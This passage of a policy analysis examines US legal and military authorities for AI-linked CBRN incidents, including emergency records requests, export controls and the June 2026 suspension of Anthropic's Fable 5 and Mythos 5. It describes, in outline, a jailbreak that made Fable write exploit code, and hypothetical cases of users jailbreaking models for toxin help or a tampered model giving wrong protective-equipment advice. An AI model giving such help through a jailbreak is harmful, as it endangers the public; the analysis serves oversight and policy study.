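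The Posse Comitatus Act doesn't restrict most military help in a CBRN incident, because rinsing a chemical off a patient or testing a powder for doctors isn't law enforcement. The Act can bar jobs that are partly police work, such as searching a suspect's kitchen for more of the powder, but Congress has written two exceptions for these.

Section 282 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code originally covered chemical and biological weapons, and since 2011 it has covered any weapon of mass destruction. The Attorney General must request military help, and the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense must jointly determine that an emergency exists. The threat must be serious, civilian expertise must not be readily available, and the military's special skills must be necessary and critical. The investigation would also have to suffer badly without them. Finally, the Secretary must find that helping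 won't harm military preparedness.

Troops may then monitor, contain, disable or dispose of the weapon. They may not arrest anyone or directly take part in searching for evidence or in collecting intelligence for law enforcement. Regulations can lift these bans when immediate action is needed to protect human life and the police cannot take it. A soldier in a protective suit could therefore pull a suspect away from a leaking container, but should leave the search of the suspect's laptop to the FBI.

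The rule for nuclear material, section 831 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, goes further. The same two officials decide, but if civilian police cannot enforce the law, troops can make arrests and carry out searches despite the Posse Comitatus Act. The section also covers radioactive isotopes made in reactors and accelerators, so it would apply to many stolen medical or industrial sources as well as to nuclear bomb material. Police who find an unlabelled powder can check whether it is radioactive long before a laboratory can tell them whether it is a toxin.

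The broadest exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of sections in Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The President can send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The President can also send them without a request if unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or if violence or a conspiracy obstructs federal law or deprives people of rights that the state fails to protect. The President must first issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse.

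A CBRN attack is not by itself grounds for invoking the Insurrection Act. Congress added natural disasters and terrorist attacks to the Act in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, and removed them in 2008. A lawyer could still argue that a poisoning plot is a conspiracy that obstructs federal law, and the Act's wording leaves much to the President's judgement. Trump threatened to use the Act in Illinois in 2025 but did not, and then threatened to use it in Minnesota, according to CBS News' *President Trump threatened to use the Insurrection Act in Chicago and Illinois*.

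| Source of authority | Who asks | Who must agree | What troops may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defence support | A civilian agency, in writing | The Secretary of Defense, for most CBRN help | Detect, decontaminate, treat, transport | No police work |
| Immediate response | A local civilian authority, by phone if necessary | The local commander | Save lives, relieve suffering, prevent great damage to property | No compulsion; review within 72 hours |
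| Section 282, weapons of mass destruction | The Attorney General | The Attorney General and the Secretary jointly | Monitor, contain, disable or dispose of the weapon | No arrests, searches or police intelligence, except to save life |
| Section 831, nuclear material | The Attorney General | The Attorney General and the Secretary jointly | Arrest and search, as well as help with the material | Only if the police are not capable |
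| Insurrection Act | A state, or nobody | The President | Enforce the law | Obstruction of the law or rebellion; proclamation first |

### The specialist units and who commands them

The first military specialists to arrive would probably come from a state's National Guard. Congress has authorised 57 Guard civil support teams, at least one in every state, each with 22 full-time members and a mobile laboratory. The team identifies the substance, judges how far it has spread and advises the local incident commander. It normally answers to the governor, so the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't apply and the team can be used without federal approval. The teams stood by at the 2026 World Cup to support Homeland Security, the FBI and local agencies, according to CPE CBRND, the Pentagon office that manages CBRN equipment.

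Governors also command larger Guard units that search wreckage, decontaminate crowds and treat casualties. An Army colonel's briefing listed these as state forces, separate from the federal units assigned to US Northern Command, the military headquarters for North America (Reyes, 2012). The main federal unit, the Defense CBRN Response Force, has about 5,200 people, most of them from the Army (Smith, 2026). In the force's 2026 validation exercise, the troops supported FEMA, the lead federal agency, according to DVIDS, the military's media service.

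Guard and federal troops at the same incident have different commanders-in-chief, the governor and the President. The usual solution is a *dual-status commander*, one officer whom both accept. The officer takes orders separately from the governor for the Guard troops and from the President for the federal ones. This helps the troops work to a single plan, but it does not merge the chains of command. If the governor wants to reopen a district and the President wants it kept closed, the officer can only report the conflict to both.

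The President's power to take control of a state's National Guard has narrowed, at least for now. In 2025 Trump put Guard troops in California, Oregon and Illinois under federal control to respond to protests, using a law that applies when the President cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". On 23 December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to let the Illinois deployment go ahead. The majority read "regular forces" as the full-time military, not the police, according to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*. It also thought the law probably applies only where the full-time military could lawfully do the job. The decision was preliminary and did not set a precedent, according to WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025).

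In October 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the California order exceeded the President's authority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). That court covers the San Francisco area, where most frontier developers are. A governor there who wanted to keep control of a civil support team during an emergency would have a fairly strong case. But the same law has a separate clause for invasion by a foreign nation, which an administration might try to apply to an attack sponsored by a foreign state.

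The specialists who respond to a nuclear device are mostly civilians. The Energy Department's Nuclear Emergency Support Team, run by the National Nuclear Security Administration, draws on scientists and engineers from the national laboratories. They search for radioactive material, work out what a device contains and advise the FBI and military bomb technicians on making it safe. Because they aren't members of the armed forces, they can work beside FBI agents without raising Posse Comitatus Act concerns. There is no civilian team quite like it for biological incidents, which is one reason officials look to the military for help.

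### When the scene is a company's servers

Section 282 is written for situations where there is a weapon to contain. The Attorney General would have trouble using the section in Case 1, where there is only a series of suspicious questions, or in Case 2, where there is only a broken safeguard. If a user's conversations did lead to a weapon, a military specialist could advise on the weapon, but if the specialist read the conversations to help detectives identify the user, that might count as collecting intelligence for law enforcement.

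The NSA has more to offer on AI than any other part of the Defense Department, and it already decides which models the June executive order covers. But it is a foreign intelligence agency, and the ordinary directive on helping civilian authorities doesn't cover assistance from intelligence units, which falls under separate rules. A health department therefore can't borrow NSA analysts the way it borrows a decontamination team.

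The rules on intelligence collection, chiefly Executive Order 12333 and the Defense Department's procedures, give intelligence agencies wide freedom to collect information about foreigners abroad. They restrict what the agencies can collect, keep and pass on about "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and many American organisations. Agencies generally need an order from a special court to target an American's private communications for intelligence.

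These rules are hard to apply to chat logs because a developer often doesn't know who its user is. The department's procedures presume that someone in the United States is a US person and that anyone elsewhere or in an unknown location is not, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A user can reverse the presumption by routing the connection through another country, so the department might mistake an American for a foreigner or presume that a foreign agent is a US person.

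Sharing too much data is a separate worry. Nearly all automated flags concern innocent people, so a developer that sent every flag to the NSA would give it an enormous number of their private conversations. Many would be with Americans, and some would include medical details or relatives' names.

Sending reports about individuals to the FBI would be safer. The FBI has both police and intelligence powers and works under rules written for domestic cases. It could pass an account's identifiers to the NSA once it had specific reasons to think the user was a foreigner abroad. The NSA could give developers warning signs to look for in their own records, much as the NNSA did for the nuclear classifier, without receiving the conversations. This would be slower than giving the NSA everything, and it might miss a foreign network that uses American accounts.

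President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11), changes little here. It forbids the national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but existing law still determines which surveillance is lawful.

### When a criminal case becomes a military one

No official is responsible for declaring that a criminal case has become a military one, and usually no declaration is needed. If the Attorney General requests troops under section 282, they join an investigation that the FBI still leads. The President can change this arrangement inside the country only under separate authority, such as the Insurrection Act.

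The President decides whether to take military action abroad, after intelligence agencies assess who was responsible and how sure they are, and the National Security Council debates the options. The President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and only Congress can declare war. International law allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, but governments disagree about how much harm a poisoning would have to do to qualify. Britain blamed the Russian state for the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, and responded by expelling diplomats and bringing criminal charges rather than using force.

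The same case can be a criminal matter at home and a military matter abroad. Finding a foreign sponsor gives the President more options overseas but does not by itself put soldiers in charge of an American hospital or crime scene.

Section 831, the federal statute on nuclear materials crimes, does not apply to what a country's military forces do in their official duties, and this exception extends to people helping them under their formal command. If a foreign officer spread radioactive material in an American city on orders, the section might not apply. In that case, its authority to use troops for arrests would not apply either, though other criminal laws still could. A criminal whom the foreign service had hired but did not formally command would probably still be covered. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense might therefore have to decide which kind of attacker they faced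 before anyone had identified the attacker.

The exception for military purposes is more likely to cause trouble. A defence official might argue that finding a foreign state's agents is national defence, so military investigators may take part without breaking the Posse Comitatus Act. This argument has some force when the evidence of a foreign link is good, but early signs of one can be very weak, particularly in AI records. In Anthropic's own review, for example, most of the state-linked research it found was ordinary civilian science. A user's connection to a military university may show little more than where the user works.

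To avoid stretching the exception, officials could record the evidence for a foreign sponsor, and their confidence in it, before military investigators join a domestic case. The Attorney General should be among those who sign this record, because federal prosecutors may have to defend the investigation in court. A review within 72 hours, as with immediate response, would prevent a mistaken suspicion from leading to a permanent military role.

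### The Defense Department as responder and customer

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11. The department might therefore have to help respond to an attack involving a model that its forces use every day. Emil Michael, the official designing the government's channel for AI incident reports, also works at the department.

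NSPM-11 intensifies this conflict. It directs the national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Otherwise, a supplier could switch off a model during an operation and endanger a unit that relies on it to read intercepted messages.

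The published text does not name the person who gives the approval, set a deadline for an answer, or make an exception for safety. It defines "AI incident response" but does not use the term elsewhere, and the definition concerns faults, attacks and data leaks in AI systems, not users who get dangerous help from them. A classified annex, which was due within 90 days, may fill some of these gaps, but a developer's night staff might not be cleared to read it.

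How much this matters depends on where the military's copy runs. If it runs on a classified network, separate from the public service, the developer can take the public version offline without affecting the military's copy. That would usually be enough in Case 2. A jailbreak that exposes dangerous biology is a much smaller threat on a closed network with a few vetted users than on a service open to millions of people.

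The developer faces a harder choice if military forces use the same commercial service as the public. Blocking one biology topic for a weekend might count as a material change, and shutting down the service would certainly disable it. Before either step, someone would have to determine whether any unit depends on the service for its missions, which the developer may have no way to check outside working hours.

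A different kind of flaw could make the military copy the most urgent one to withdraw. Suppose engineers discover that someone has tampered with a model so that it gives subtly wrong advice about protective equipment. Troops who rely on it are in more danger with it than without it. Under NSPM-11, the developer should not be able to switch off the military copy unilaterally. Much like the developer of the open-weight model in Case 4, it can only explain the problem and ask someone else to act.

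When the military and the public use the same AI model, contracts could settle most questions about restricting it in advance. They could keep the military and public copies separate, let the developer restrict the public copy immediately, and name a duty officer who must answer requests about the military copy within, say, two hours. They could also name a replacement model. NSPM-11 already directs agencies to use models from several suppliers, which should make withdrawing any one less disruptive.

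The government can still order a withdrawal itself, as it did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the memorandum. The restriction therefore mainly affects the company, which may be the first to know that something is wrong.

Companies also have reason to worry about how the department would treat them. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that in contract talks in February, Anthropic wanted the department to agree not to use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute was in federal court in September.

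NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. One emergency shutdown would be unlikely to count as repeated action, but a company with a large defence contract might still hesitate over a second or third shutdown.

As a customer, the department can test a model on classified problems and has a strong interest in learning about flaws early. But an office that needs a model to keep working shouldn't have the final say on whether the public version is safe enough to stay online. CAISI could make that technical judgement, and a White House official could settle any dispute about military needs. The department's CBRN units could advise on the danger without answering to the people who buy its AI.

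### How large a part should the military play?

Supporters of a larger military role point to expertise, clearances and speed. The Defense Department's laboratories and detection teams prepare for weapons most civilian doctors will never see. Its specialists already have the clearances that Hersman found hard to arrange for company staff. Joint Task Force Civil Support, the headquarters for the department's domestic CBRN forces, has staff on call at all hours.

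Responders can get the first two advantages without the military taking the lead. A toxin specialist from an Army laboratory is just as useful to a health department that stays in charge. Clearances help with classified intelligence, but most of the urgent facts in Case 3, such as the name of the toxin, needn't be classified.

How quickly military help arrives depends on the unit. A civil support team can leave within hours on a governor's order, and a local base can respond to a phone call. A force of 5,200 people takes much longer to assemble and move, and it normally needs the Secretary's approval. In a small poisoning, doctors would probably have identified the substance before that force arrived. It would be far more useful after a nuclear explosion or a large chemical attack, when thousands of people might need decontamination.

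A city that lets its own capacity decline because it expects the Army to come also risks finding those troops unavailable, which is easy to overlook in peacetime. The Secretary must consider readiness before lending troops, and commanders answering a local request should meet their own department's needs first. If a hostile state sponsored an attack on an American city during a war, the CBRN units the city was counting on might be needed abroad.

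One argument for civilian control is that patients may be reluctant to tell a soldier where they have been or what they have taken, particularly if they fear arrest or deportation. Just Security reported that the Trump administration acknowledged a related problem in the Illinois case, telling the Supreme Court that the full-time military was less suited than the Guard to protecting federal staff on city streets because its main job is to win wars. That argument concerned crowds and protests, so it has little bearing on laboratory work, but it would apply to troops guarding a quarantined neighbourhood.

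Civilian control also protects the prosecution. FBI agents know how to record who handled a sample and how to get a warrant for a suspect's conversations. If military investigators did this work without clear authority, a defence lawyer would challenge the evidence and might succeed.

The strongest argument against the present limits on military authority is that two senior officials may spend an hour discussing section 282 while a weapon leaks. The law's exception for saving life partly addresses this, and local commanders have their own authority to respond. To reduce the remaining delay, both officials can name deputies to decide for them, within limits the section sets, and rehearse the decision in advance. That would save more time than giving the military general police powers, and it would keep the ordinary limits in place for the far more common cases in which no weapon is leaking.

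Britain reaches a similar division with fewer statutes. Under its rules on *military aid to the civil authorities*, a civilian body asks for military help through its government department, and defence ministers normally decide. The body should show that it lacks the capability or can't act quickly enough, and it usually pays for the help. If life is in immediate danger, commanders can act without ministers' approval. Britain has no Posse Comitatus Act, so soldiers helping the police rely mostly on the same legal powers as any other citizen. The police keep control of the investigation.

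Britain's main laboratory for chemical and biological weapons, at Porton Down, belongs to the Ministry of Defence but has a largely civilian staff. It can therefore identify a poison for doctors and police without anyone deploying troops. Much of the British arrangement depends on policy, which is its weakness, because ministers can change policy more easily than Congress can change a criminal law.

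### Case 3 with a suspected state sponsor

Suppose the poisoning in Case 3 unfolds as before, except that the governor sends a civil support team at hour 8. The team's mobile laboratory rules out several industrial chemicals, which helps the state laboratory choose its next tests. Nobody invokes section 282, because its conditions aren't met and civilian experts and a state team have the powder under control.

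At hour 18, bank records show that a company linked to a foreign intelligence service has been paying the suspect. The doctors continue the same treatment, which doesn't depend on who paid for the attack. The FBI still leads the investigation and tells ODNI about the payments. The NSA starts looking for the company's contacts abroad but does not receive the suspect's conversations, because he lives in the United States and may be a citizen.

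Of the four other accounts that the developer finds at hour 24, two appear to be in the United States and two abroad. The FBI investigates the US accounts and passes the identifiers of the foreign ones to the NSA, after checking that the users' software isn't just making them appear to be abroad. The developer wants to block the jailbreak's wording everywhere. Its contract with the Pentagon allows it to change the public service immediately, and the duty officer approves the same change for the military copy an hour later. Without such a contract, the company might still be trying to find out who could approve the change.

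At hour 30, an intercepted message suggests that a second, larger container is in a warehouse in another city. Police there have no suitable protective equipment, and the nearest civil support team is at another incident hours away. The Attorney General now has good grounds to ask for help under section 282, and the Secretary of Defense agrees. A military team enters the warehouse and seals the container. FBI agents collect the evidence once it is safe to enter, and the intelligence agencies release an unclassified warning to local hospitals without revealing how they learned of the container.

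The President may take days or weeks to decide how to respond to the foreign government, and the evidence against it could prove misleading in the meantime. The payments might have been wages for translation work, or another criminal might have planted the link. If so, the President would have avoided retaliating against the wrong country, and the FBI would still have a poisoning case built on evidence its own agents had gathered.

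## What a government can require of the developer

In Case 3, the developer found copies of the suspect's conversations, sent them to the FBI and blocked the jailbreak, all without a court order. If it had refused, American officials could have forced it to take some of those steps within hours, but they had no clear power to make it take others. The table lists what responders might ask for, starting with the least intrusive request.

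| Request | If the developer is willing | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve a user's records | It can keep them | A written request binds most communications and data companies for 90 days |
| Identify the user and hand over conversations | It may do so in an emergency | A subpoena for basic account details, a warrant for conversations |
| Search for similar accounts | It can search its own records | A warrant, which a court may find too broad |
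| Tighten safeguards | It can start at once | No clear federal power |
| Restrict access | It can block a subject, a country or a group of users | Export controls, for foreign users only |
| Withdraw the model | It can switch off any model it runs | No general power, though export controls had this effect in June 2026 |

### Getting the records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers the first two requests. Under section 2703(f) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a provider must preserve its records for 90 days when a government agency asks, and the agency can renew the request for another 90. No judge has to approve the request, because nobody reads the records at this stage. In Case 3, a detective could have made this request at hour 7, before the company's automatic deletion erased its copies. The request can't recover records already deleted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government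 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions a 30-day retention rule for Fable data, which the company introduced to investigate jailbreaks.

Section 2702 normally forbids a provider to give the government its customers' communications, but the provider may do so if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. A similar exception covers account details. Disclosure is voluntary in both cases, so police can describe the emergency but can't use the section to demand anything.

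Congress removed the word "immediate" from this exception in 2002, so the law is somewhat looser than the "imminent" standard that kept OpenAI from calling the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A developer that honestly believed the user in Case 1 was making a toxin would have a fair argument for disclosure, even if an attack might be months away. It would still need a reason why the police couldn't wait for a warrant.

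If the developer refuses, investigators can use a subpoena to get the user's name, payment method and connection records. To read the conversations, they generally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. Judges can approve warrants by phone at night, so getting one needn't take long in Case 3. It would be much harder in Case 1, where every question could plausibly be research, so the FBI might identify the user well before it can lawfully read the conversations.

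It isn't settled whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for companies that carry messages between people or that store and process data for the public, and a chatbot developer fits the second description only loosely. If a court decided the Act didn't apply, developers would be freer to give conversations to the government voluntarily, but they would not have to preserve them on request.

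Searching for similar accounts raises a different problem, since a warrant must describe what police are looking for. A demand for everyone who has asked about a particular toxin resembles a "reverse keyword" warrant, in which police ask a search company who has looked up an address or a name. In 2023 the Colorado Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence from one in an arson case because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not endorse such warrants in general. Searching for one toxin would return many pharmacologists' accounts. It would be easier to defend a search for the exact wording of a jailbreak, as in Case 3, because it would affect far fewer innocent people.

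### Changing or restricting the model

No federal law gives an agency a general power to order a developer to improve its biology filter. A court might try to use the All Writs Act of 1789, as a magistrate did in 2016 when she ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone. California can fine a large developer that ignores its own published safety framework, but a fine would come too late to help during an incident.

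The Defense Production Act of 1950 is less useful here than it appears. It lets the President move government orders to the front of a company's queue, allocate materials and services, and collect information from industry. Its definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness, so officials could use it to get urgent testing time on a developer's computers or to demand test results. President Biden's 2023 order requiring reports on large models relied on the Act. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

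The Act is much better suited to making a company supply something than to making it stop supplying it. It restricts the government's control over general distribution in the civilian market unless the material is scarce and essential to defence, and a chatbot with a broken safeguard would not easily fit that description. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

That leaves export controls, which the Commerce Department administers through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China before it used one against a frontier model in June 2026.

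### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders on 9 June. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had advance notice of the launch and did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening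 or the next morning.

Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the effort to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. An official told Axios that the talks began early Friday and lasted for hours. The Anthropic source instead described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

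Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks reached an impasse on Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Public access returned the next day.

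By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for testing and assign staff to work alongside government evaluators.

The legal basis was weak in places. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. The essay gives two reasons to doubt that using a model counts as an export: the user receives an answer but not the weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as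 a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the framework at least plausible because a dangerous answer might itself count as controlled technology. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but Commerce lifted the order a week later.

The export law would suit a biological case better in one respect, because it allows Commerce to inform a company privately that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security. But it would still be unclear whether chatting with a model counts as exporting, and the restriction would still apply only to foreigners. The June order cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that verified nationality could have obeyed the same order and kept serving an American attacker.

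### Two accounts of the cause

Anthropic called the trigger a narrow jailbreak. It said Amazon's technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this exposed a few minor vulnerabilities other public models could also find. In one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day.

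Officials gave a different reason, saying Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or take the model down. According to Rozenshtein, White House adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and called the controls a reluctant last resort. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the affair.

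Earlier disputes complicate both accounts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Officials did not give that refusal as their reason, and Sacks denied any connection. Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had upset officials by adding about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* described another worry, but Anthropic said officials had not raised it in their talks about Fable.

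Anthropic has the better case on the technical question. It named the models that could match Fable's results, so others could repeat the comparison, and it reported that CAISI's testers found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. The officials' complaint about its attitude is harder to dismiss. Anthropic eventually built a filter for the technique, and a firm offer to start on one that Friday afternoon might have kept the models online.

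### Contact, lead and procedure

The warning reached the government because a chief executive happened to have a call booked with the White House. Officials then had trouble reaching Amodei. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that they were told he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic's spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic had offered them other leaders to speak to in the meantime.

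Even by the company's account, everyone was waiting for one man. A duty officer at Anthropic with authority to restrict a model could have started work while the executives argued. Anthropic has since promised that a team will monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the July text from Representative Lori Trahan's office, would require large developers to register a first, second and third point of contact, but it would not require any of those contacts to answer at night.

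It was also unclear who led for the government. Bessent had taken charge of the response to Mythos because he was worried about the banks, Lutnick had the legal power, and the NSA was pressing for action. None of them had to wait for CAISI's technical opinion.

The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting one, with four measures: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much more work an attacker must do, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first measure, and officials could have checked that over a weekend by trying the same request on other models.

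Engineers can quickly check a piece of attack code by running it on a spare computer, but nobody can safely test a recipe for a pathogen that way. Officials would have to rely on the judgement of a few specialists, some of whose knowledge is secret. They would also have less time to recover from a mistake. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) notes that software companies could use a few weeks' warning to patch their products, while vaccines and protective stockpiles take far longer.

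The June case also involved no patient, suspect or health agency, so it is no evidence of whether switching off a model would stop an attack already under way or only warn the attacker that police were close. It does show that the government can get a frontier model taken offline within a day of a warning, even without a law written for that purpose.

### The emergency powers before Congress

Three bills would give the Commerce Department a power written specifically for AI. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed public guide to how such a power might work. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, based on a preliminary determination.

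According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. The Attorney General could sue to enforce them in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to act quickly. Wilful violations could be punished by up to ten years in prison, and civil penalties could reach $10 million a day for each violation. Trahan has since revised the bill, so these terms may have changed.

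Of the other two bills, the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could often refuse permission instead of ordering a recall. The SAFE AI draft combines safety standards with the emergency power that would take effect almost at once. Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in all three current bills, but not the standard of proof, the length of an order or the route of appeal, which would determine how much protection a developer had on the first night of an emergency.

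The word "imminent" could cause the same difficulty in Case 2 as it does in OpenAI's standard for calling the police. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power might also not cover a small model specialised in biology, even if it was dangerous. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, points out that it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that officials could raise this threshold but not lower it.

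### Speed, fairness and the cost of switching off

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but says it should do so under a transparent law based on technical facts. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the June order was a serious problem even if the danger was real, because officials improvised with powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Such an order is hard to challenge because export law exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary judicial review. A company can appeal to the department itself, but can make only a narrow set of arguments in court.

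A government can restrict a model before a trial and still treat the developer fairly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI order could work similarly. Officials could restrict a model immediately, but they would have to give the developer written reasons within a day and persuade a judge within two weeks to keep the restriction in place. If the reasons were classified, an employee of the developer with a security clearance could read them. By comparison, 45 days is a long time to keep a company's main product off the market on a preliminary determination.

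A full withdrawal also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital may have built a model into the software that summarises patients' notes, and security teams use models to find flaws before attackers do. In June, Anthropic's older models stayed online, so customers could fall back on them, but a hospital would still have to check that its software worked with the older model. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists switching to a backup system or an earlier version among the possible measures. It also lists the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

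The choice often depends on whether a narrower step would work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a biology jailbreak carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people, which is an expected loss of five lives:

5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 5

If blocking all detailed biology questions would prevent 90% of that loss, it would save 4.5 expected lives. Withdrawing the whole model would save the other 0.5, but shutting it off in hospitals might easily lead to more deaths than that. If the jailbreak also works against the block, so that the block prevents only 30% of the loss, withdrawal would save another 3.5 lives and the case for it would be much stronger. Both measures would save fewer lives if attackers could get the same help from a competitor's model.

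Officials should therefore first ask whether engineers can reliably block the dangerous subject, and a second team such as CAISI should test the answer. If nobody knows by morning, taking the model offline for a few days is defensible for biology, though it wasn't for Amazon's list of minor software flaws. Hospitals and vetted defenders could keep access through separate accounts if the developer knew who they were. The government did something similar on 26 June, when it restored Mythos to selected organisations before the public got Fable back.

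### Case 4, where nobody can withdraw the model

The suspect in Case 4 ran an open-weight model on their own computer, so the three most intrusive requests in the table are useless. Export controls wouldn't help much either, because the rules generally exempt software that its maker has already published, and this developer is abroad.

Investigators can still get the records, perhaps more easily than from a company. With a warrant, they can search the suspect's computer, which may hold every conversation the suspect had with the model. They would not have to contend with a company's deletion schedule or a dispute about the Stored Communications Act. They can also run an identical copy of the model offline in a government laboratory and ask it the suspect's questions. This would show roughly what the suspect could have learned and help chemists decide what to look for in the house. The developer's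 engineers could speed this up, but their help would be voluntary.

Websites that host the altered model can remove it, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. Both steps would make the model harder for a newcomer to find, but they wouldn't remove existing copies. Nobody has a list of the people who already have the model, so there is no equivalent to the search for similar accounts that worked in Case 3.

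Governments can do more before a model's release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop tests for open models that assume users will remove the safeguards. They acknowledge that few highly capable models might pass, which would amount to a ban on the most useful open releases. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) opposes such restrictions and cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. If that estimate is right, anyone could download a similar model less than a year after a closed one is suspended.

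The Stimson Center concludes that governments should spend the time strengthening their defences. That advice concerns cyberattacks and is harder to follow in biology, where Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience nearly impossible. They still recommend screening DNA orders, monitoring for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. These defences are worth having, and all of them work regardless of which model an attacker used. In Case 4 a supplier noticed the strange order, and the most useful call the police could make next is to other suppliers, to ask whether anyone else has placed a similar one.

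## Cases that cross borders

In Case 1 (the flagged account), the developer, the user and the likely victims could all be in different countries. Suppose the developer is in San Francisco and the user appears to be in South Africa. After three weeks of questions about a toxin, the user starts asking about the crowds at a music festival in Portugal, but still hasn't threatened anyone.

The quickest way to send a warning today is through the police. If the developer decides to report the account, it can call the FBI, which has agents, known as legal attachés, in dozens of US embassies. They can give the account details to the South African police and warn the Portuguese. Interpol, which links police forces in 196 countries, can also pass on the warning. The September tip that led Hungarian police to a 16-year-old went from an AI company to the FBI and then abroad, so this route can work when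 a user has made violent threats.

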